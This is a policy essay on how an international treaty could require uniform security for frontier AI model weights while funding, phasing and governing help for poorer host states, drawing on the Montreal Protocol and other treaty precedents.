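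The two deadlines also created a black market. In the mid-1990s, smugglers brought thousands of tonnes of CFCs into the United States, where many older cars still needed them for air conditioning. Some of the CFCs came from developing countries that could still make them legally.

A more serious violation came after the deadlines for all members had passed. In 2018 the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that annual emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly 25 percent, after 2012. Reported production was close to zero, so somebody was making it secretly. The next year, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Foam makers there told investigators that they used CFC-11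 because it was cheaper and worked well.

China had accepted $150 million from the fund to close its CFC production. The money paid for closing known factories but could not prevent new ones from opening. Chinese authorities raided producers and tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. The episode probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly.

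### What the six cases have in common

| Regime | The same for all members | What differs | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-sea mining | A sponsor's general duties | Precaution, by technical capability; training and reserved areas | Small states still sponsor foreign-owned companies, without lighter general duties |
| Shipping | Rules for ships of any flag | Technical help; a planned fund | Efficiency standard in force; carbon price and fund blocked |
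| Nuclear material | Protection by category of material | Voluntary help | Wide membership; no outside check on the guards |
| Resolution 1540 | Laws and controls in every state | Help on request | 185 first reports by 2023, but only 38 action plans |
| Pandemics | Duty to strengthen prevention | Pace, by national capacity; promised help | No record of compliance yet |
| Ozone | Final phase-out | Ten-year delay; paid incremental costs | Success, with some cheating |

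Negotiators have been least willing to lower a standard when a company could relocate to take advantage of it, or when someone could steal what needed guarding. They have more readily allowed for a state's capacity when the duty was to gather knowledge or build institutions, as with precaution at sea and disease surveillance. Custody of frontier weights belongs with the stricter duties because weights are easy to move and attractive to steal. Most of the general duties belong with those that allow for capacity.

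Six cases cannot prove that a lighter custody duty would fail, because no group of states has tried guarding plutonium under easier rules for poorer members. Uniform wording also hides large differences in practice, and it may suit powerful states that already meet the standard. But the cases offer few precedents for a lighter duty. A lawyer arguing for one on behalf of a poor host state would have to rely mainly on the laboratory wording in the Pandemic Agreement and the phrase "reasonable and practicable" in the nuclear convention.

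### Would the ozone model work for weights?

The ozone treaty is the only one of the six in which poorer members had a long delay, received large and reliable payments, and reached the common standard. Security for AI model weights lacks several of the conditions that made this possible.

The Montreal Protocol's delay for developing countries did limited harm because ozone damage builds up gradually, as warming does, and the limit of 0.3 kilograms per person kept the exception small. Even when secret factories released thousands of extra tonnes of CFC-11, they set back the ozone layer's recovery only slightly, and it continued once they stopped. Stopping later thefts would not undo the theft of an AI model.

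Substitutes for CFCs kept the Montreal Protocol's payments to poorer countries manageable. A refrigerator factory that switched to another coolant needed help with new equipment once, and afterward its only reason to buy CFCs was that they might be cheaper. Guards, staff vetting and security tests cost money for as long as the model weights are stored, so a fund for AI security would need to keep paying. Open-weight and weaker models are only partial substitutes for the frontier models that need this protection.

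Cheating on CFCs could also be detected from abroad. Scientists in other countries could measure the gas in the air and use wind patterns to trace it to its source, though they still took years to find the cause. Nobody can detect a stolen model this way, and the host may have as much reason as the thief to stay quiet.

Other conditions carry over to AI. A few companies in a few countries made most CFCs, and even fewer make frontier models, so a treaty would need the consent of only a small number of producers. The CFC-producing countries also had strong self-interested reasons to act. In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that controlling CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits even if no other country joined, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Countries that produce frontier models have a similar interest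 in protecting their best models.

The Montreal Protocol's trade rules, which Schwab wants to imitate for AI, made it expensive for countries to stay out because members could not trade CFCs with non-members.

The fund and the common final standard are therefore better models for AI than the ten-year delay, at least for a country that would hold frontier weights while it prepared to protect them.

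## What help or delay could poorer states be given without lowering the standard?

A poor host state can receive money, experts, extra time and simpler paperwork while its copy of a model stays as well guarded as any other. This help is safe if the weights arrive only after the protection is in place. But that condition is unfair to the poor state, because it goes without the model if a donor fails to pay.

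### Paying the incremental cost

As an invented example, suppose meeting the standard for a certain model at a new national data center costs $100 million over five years. The government would have spent $20 million on security there anyway to protect tax and medical records. An international fund would pay the incremental cost of $80 million.

| Item, over five years (invented figures) | Without the treaty | With the standard | The fund pays |
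|---|---|---|---|
| Building and equipment | $10 million | $50 million | $40 million |
| Guards, vetting and testing | $10 million | $50 million | $40 million |
| Total | $20 million | $100 million | $80 million |

Nobody can observe what the government would have spent. If its officials claim $5 million instead of $20 million, the fund pays $95 million instead of $80 million for the same protection. A treaty could avoid this guesswork by fixing the baseline at the cost of SL2, a level of security a careful operator would want anyway. The fund would then pay the difference between the cost of SL2 and the cost of the required level.

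Running costs are harder to cover. According to UNEP, the ozone fund pays recurring extra costs only for a transition period. Under that rule, the funding in the example might stop after five years, when the guards would still need wages. The host would then have to find an extra $8 million a year or give up the weights.

The company that earns money from the site should pay first. To cover the remaining cost, the treaty could copy the ozone fund, which charges developed countries in proportion to their shares of the UN budget. Those shares mostly reflect national income, so this approach follows the capacity ground of CBDR-RC. An extra charge on producer states would follow the contribution ground.

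Donors could provide this help out of self-interest. *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid* (Jayaraman and Kanbur, 1999) models a rich country that shares a public good with a poor one. In the basic case, where contributions add up, the rich country does equally well by helping the poor one or by contributing more itself. In a weakest-link problem, where the lowest contribution determines everyone's protection, the rich country achieves nothing by raising its own contribution, so it gains from helping if the extra protection is worth more to it than the money.

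*Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) studies agreements among many unequal states. In its model, cooperation fails without payments between states, but well-designed payments can keep every state in the agreement. They give each member what it would have had by leaving, plus a share of any joint gain. In the example, a host that left would save $80 million but lose some safety, so a payment of slightly less than $80 million might persuade it to stay.

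Donors have a free-rider problem too. Arce M. and Sandler (2002), in *Regional Public Goods*, point out that states can finance a weakest-link good without producing it, and that contributions to a common fund add up. If 20 donors owe $4 million each, each would like the other 19 to pay. Even one missing share could do disproportionate damage, since the remaining $76 million might pay for everything except staff vetting. Fixed shares, due before the weights arrive, would make it harder for donors to leave the bill to others.

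An independent body could estimate the total funding poorer states would need. The ozone treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel does this for the treaty's fund, most recently in *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), which covers 2027 to 2029. A similar panel for AI could publish typical costs for each security level without describing any particular site.

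Accountants can check how the $80 million was spent, but not whether a spy could get in. The fund should also send security testers and release the money in stages as the site passes their tests. The host might reasonably fear that foreign testers would learn their way around its network. It could choose the testers from an approved list drawn from several countries and have them try to steal a dummy file before any real weights arrived.

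### When hosting elsewhere is cheaper

Suppose a secure data center in a neighboring country could serve the same users for $15 million. The fund could give five countries access that way for less than the $80 million it would spend on one new site. The fund therefore has a strong reason to pay only $15 million and let a government that still wants its own copy raise the other $65 million.

The ozone treaty's members faced a similar choice. Under UNEP's *Annex IV*, which sets out the costs their fund can cover, the fund should choose the most cost-effective option but take account of the recipient's "national industrial strategy" and consider how to avoid deindustrialization. Without such an allowance, a fund could always tell a poor country to buy from a richer one.

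For weights, a fair rule would be to pay for the cheapest arrangement that gives the country the same service on dependable terms. The fund should pay the full $80 million if other states want a copy in that country, or if no supplier abroad will guarantee access. It should not do so just because the country wants to own an impressive data center, since that would leave less money for other poor countries.

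### Sending money or protection

A donor can also supply protection directly, for example by sending testers and equipment or by building the site. In a 2002 model of weakest-link goods, the economists Vicary and Sandler compared this with sending money. According to Arce M. and Sandler, the comparison showed that a donor with a comparative advantage in the work should do it itself, while others may do more good by sending cash. During the 1995 Ebola outbreak in Zaire, a few countries sent medical staff and the rest sent money.

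Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, add that in the same model cash may leave both countries better off if they are equally good at the work. They tested both forms of aid on students in New Zealand, who played in pairs as a rich and a poor country. In each of 30 rounds, a pair started with 10 tokens between them. Players first decided how much aid to give, either in cash or, in other sessions, by paying directly into the other player's public project. Each player then divided the remaining tokens between private spending and a project at home. The smaller of the two projects determined how much both players gained from the public good.

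According to the theory, the smaller project should have reached 3 tokens with either kind of aid. Its averages over the last 20 rounds were lower, and which kind of aid worked better depended on how unequal the players were.

| Starting tokens, rich and poor | Smaller project with cash aid | Smaller project with in-kind aid |
|---|---|---|
| 6.25 and 3.75 | 2.42 | 2.20 |
| 8.25 and 1.75 | 2.46 | 2.77 |

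When the gap was large, poor players spent more on themselves if they received aid as cash. When the gap was small, in-kind aid led to more waste, because the two projects more often ended up at different sizes. Rich players who could choose preferred to give in kind in both cases, though this was not always best for them.

In the experiment by Lei and colleagues, students dividing tokens were a rough stand-in for governments, and donors could not attach conditions to their cash. A fund that pays in stages after inspections would prevent much of the diversion they saw. The result still gives some support to in-kind aid for a very poor host with weak control over its budget.

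Kanbur and Sandler would put ordinary aid into a common pool for a poor country's general budget and fund international public goods separately. Money for custody belongs in the separate channel, because a government could spend general budget support on roads or salaries, which may be better for its own people but would not protect the model.

By Vicary and Sandler's reasoning, powerful states should directly supply what they are best at providing, such as intelligence about attackers, expert testers and protected chips. Money is better for guards and fences, which the host can buy locally, and for background checks, since local officials know more about an applicant's family and past employers. Stauffacher warns that donated hardware is useless without power, connectivity and engineers, and that higher salaries abroad draw trained people away. The aid therefore has to cover reliable electricity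 and wages high enough to keep the staff.

When aid is given in kind, foreign specialists who secure a government's network also learn how to break into it, a drawback that matters more for AI than for Ebola. The host could reduce this risk by having one country's specialists design the defenses and another's test them, and by keeping the AI site separate from its ministries' computers.

### Extra time without the weights

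A grace period is safe if the state holds no protected weights until it meets the standard. Inspectors would test the site, and the developer would send a copy only after the site passed. If a state already had a copy when the treaty began, the developer could erase it, serve the model to the country from abroad until the site was ready, and then restore the copy. Erasing and restoring a copy is much easier than moving a factory out and back.

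This is a smaller concession than a grace period for CFCs or greenhouse gases, because a country can keep polluting during the grace period, but a state waiting for model weights has to do without them.

A waiting period alone arguably gives the state nothing, since a state with no weights has no custody duty anyway. The treaty would have to attach promises to the waiting period to make it worth having. Funding and training could begin immediately, and producer states could promise not to cite weak security as a reason to withhold weights from a site that had met the standard.

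The promise should cover a level of security rather than a named model. If closed models lead open-weight ones by about half a year in cyberattack ability, as AISI estimated, a site that takes three years to prepare may be ready long after the original model has lost its special value. If the standard rises during those years because attackers improve, the fund should pay the extra cost, since the poor state did not cause the delay or the new threat.

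The state could also start with less dangerous models, hosting ones that need only SL3 while it trains staff and installs equipment for SL4. Its engineers would gain experience, and the site would earn some money before the government had to pay the full cost of SL4.

### Easier general duties

General duties leave more room for differences, though not every part of them can wait.

| General duty | What could be easier | What should stay the same |
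|---|---|---|
| Regular reports | A short form every three years | An up-to-date list of sites with protected weights |
| Law against weight theft | A later deadline, and a model law to copy | Use of existing laws on theft and hacking |
| Incident reports | More time and outside help for the technical analysis | An immediate warning to other states |
| Investigations | Foreign specialists to examine the computers | Preserving evidence and answering urgent requests |
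| Registering weights | Help with setting up the register | Registration before the weights arrive |

A long delay in passing criminal laws could harm other countries. In 2000 the ILOVEYOU computer worm spread around the world from the Philippines. Prosecutors there dropped the charges against the suspect because no Philippine law then covered what he was accused of. Someone who stole an AI system's weights, or helped to sell them, could exploit a similar gap. Two or three years might be enough for a small government to adapt a model law, but a ten-year delay would let thieves operate from that country without being prosecuted.

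Within those limits, each government could decide what to do first. According to UNEP, the ozone fund's rules on HFCs, refrigerants that warm the climate, let developing countries choose which industries and technologies to start with. Similarly, one government might begin by training police and another by opening an office for incident reports.

### Using a model hosted elsewhere

Some states could leave the model's weights abroad and get guaranteed use of the model in return. A contract could reserve computing capacity for the country's hospitals and ministries, fix the price, and require long notice before any interruption. This would meet many of developing countries' calls for access without creating another copy of the weights to guard.

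Relying on a foreign AI supplier would make a poorer state less independent. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) warn in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that most countries may come to rely on foreign AI for growth and public services while having little influence over how it develops. Any guarantee also depends on the supplier's government, as customers learned when the United States had two Anthropic models withdrawn in June 2026. A country could protect itself by using suppliers in two rival states and keeping a weaker open-weight model ready on local computers, where no foreign government could switch it off.

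### When donors do not pay

Article 4(7) of the UNFCCC makes developing countries' performance depend on the help they receive. Suppose an AI treaty used the same wording, and a fund paid for a building where a developing country could keep a model's weights. The weights arrive, but in the third year the donors stop paying the $8 million a year for guards and testing. The government cuts the staff and keeps the model. It has an excuse under the treaty, even though the weights are no longer safe.

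The ozone treaty has a more detailed version of this rule. Under UNEP's *Article 5*, a developing country can announce that it has taken "all practicable steps" but cannot comply because the promised money or technology did not arrive. The other members consider its case at their next meeting and cannot start the non-compliance procedure before then. Members usually meet once a year, and under a similar rule for AI security, a thief could copy a poorly guarded model before the next meeting.

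Donor default was a problem in the ozone fund's early years. *The Future of the Montreal Protocol* (Duval 1999) reports that by October 1994, donors had paid only $216 million of the $393 million they had pledged for 1991 to 1994. The fund had spent just $25 million of that. India threatened to leave the treaty unless the donors paid. In 1996 China's government said it could not meet its commitments without more money and technology, while its planners aimed for a 30 percent increase in refrigerators that used CFCs.

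A treaty on weights could instead postpone hosting if donors default. The developer would not send the weights until the money arrived, and would remove them if the money later stopped. This keeps the model safe but puts the loss on the poor state, which may already have built the site, trained staff and turned down other investors. The donors save their money, and a producer state might even gain from defaulting, because its companies would keep the customers that the new site would have served.

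A penalty would have to outweigh these gains. Suppose, with more invented figures, that one producer state owes half of the $80 million. If it defaults before paying anything, it saves $40 million and its companies keep business worth $15 million, so a penalty below $55 million would leave default profitable.

The treaty could require the defaulting state to refund the $10 million that the poor host country spent on the building and to provide free access to the same model from abroad. If that access cost $12 million a year for five years, the total penalty would be $70 million. The host would get its money back and the service it expected, but it would still lack its own copy of the model. This would be fairer than a fine paid into the fund, which might not help the host.

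The penalty may be hard to enforce, because a state that rejects its original debt may also reject the penalty. Duval reports that the United States argued that contributions to the ozone fund were not a legal obligation, though she finds a very strong case that they were.

Payment in advance is therefore safer. Before construction began, donors could deposit $40 million for the building and $16 million for two years of extra running costs, then top up the deposit every year. If it fell to $8 million, enough for one year, the host could start moving its users to a service abroad while the guards were still at work, and the developer would erase the weights before the money ran out. Donors may refuse to deposit so much so early, but the poor state would at least find out before it had spent anything.

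### Paying for neglect

Help can encourage recipients to do less for themselves, which economists call *moral hazard*. Arce M. and Sandler note that the weakest-link structure gives donors a reason to do more and recipients a reason to do less. A government might cancel $20 million of planned security spending because it expects the fund to cover it. A company might put its next site in a poor country so that the fund pays for guards it would have hired anyway. At worst, a government might leave a model poorly secured until frightened neighbors paid to protect it.

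To limit abuse, the ozone fund does not pay for factories built after a cut-off date. Otherwise, a company could build a CFC plant just to collect payment for closing it. A strict cut-off for AI sites would exclude the states an AI security fund should help, because most poor countries have no sites yet. The AI fund could instead approve each site before construction and require the company to pay what it would spend on the same protection in a rich country.

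The rule of no weights without security keeps a government from using the threat of neglect to bargain for aid. If it dismisses its guards, it loses the model. The exception is a government that seizes the copy of the model and refuses to let the developer erase it. The other members would then have to treat the seizure as theft, not as a request for aid.

### Ending the help as states grow richer

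The climate treaties have no automatic way to move a country out of the group that receives help. An AI fund could pay a smaller share of a country's costs as its income rises, using a formula that members agree on in advance. It might pay the whole incremental cost for countries with incomes up to $4,000 a person, and nothing from $14,000, which is close to the line the World Bank used for high-income countries in 2023. Between those incomes, the fund's share would fall steadily, so a country at $9,000 would get half, or $40 million of the $80 million.

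Reducing the fund's share gradually as a country's income rises avoids a sudden loss of money at a single threshold. The fund could use average income over three years and raise its share again if incomes fell. A state whose companies began developing frontier models would leave the scheme at once, whatever its average income, because it would have become a producer state.

A government could object that its budget may grow more slowly than its average income, especially if foreign companies earn much of the profit. This is a good reason to reduce the subsidy slowly and announce each cut years ahead, but not a strong reason to keep it in full indefinitely. Every state has the same security standard under this scheme, so an error in the formula would make the wrong government pay but would not leave weights unguarded, as long as any host that could no longer pay gave up its copy.

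### Who decides which countries may host

States that pay for security could use their funding to control who gets AI. They might delay an inspection, demand that the host state buy their companies' chips, or expect its vote at the UN. Dennis and colleagues suggest tying access to compliance with safety rules to bring countries into international agreements. They also warn that powerful states could use the same benefits to force weaker ones to adopt policies against their own interests.

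This objection would defeat a scheme in which donors approved each host themselves. A treaty could limit donors' power by giving poor states half the votes in the fund, as the ozone treaty does, and by allowing only conditions that concern security. The same inspectors would apply the same tests to sites in rich countries, such as those in Virginia. They would have to decide within a fixed time, such as 90 days, and explain any refusal. A state that disagreed could appeal to a panel with no members from the donors or from companies that compete with the site.

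These rules would improve poor countries' position, because producer states can already withhold weights from them without giving a reason. But a treaty can hardly order a private company to send its best model abroad, and a producer state might still refuse because it distrusted the host's government. A country could therefore pass every test and still receive no model for its data center. If no developer sent one within two years, the producer states should owe that country the same guaranteed access as if they had failed to pay.
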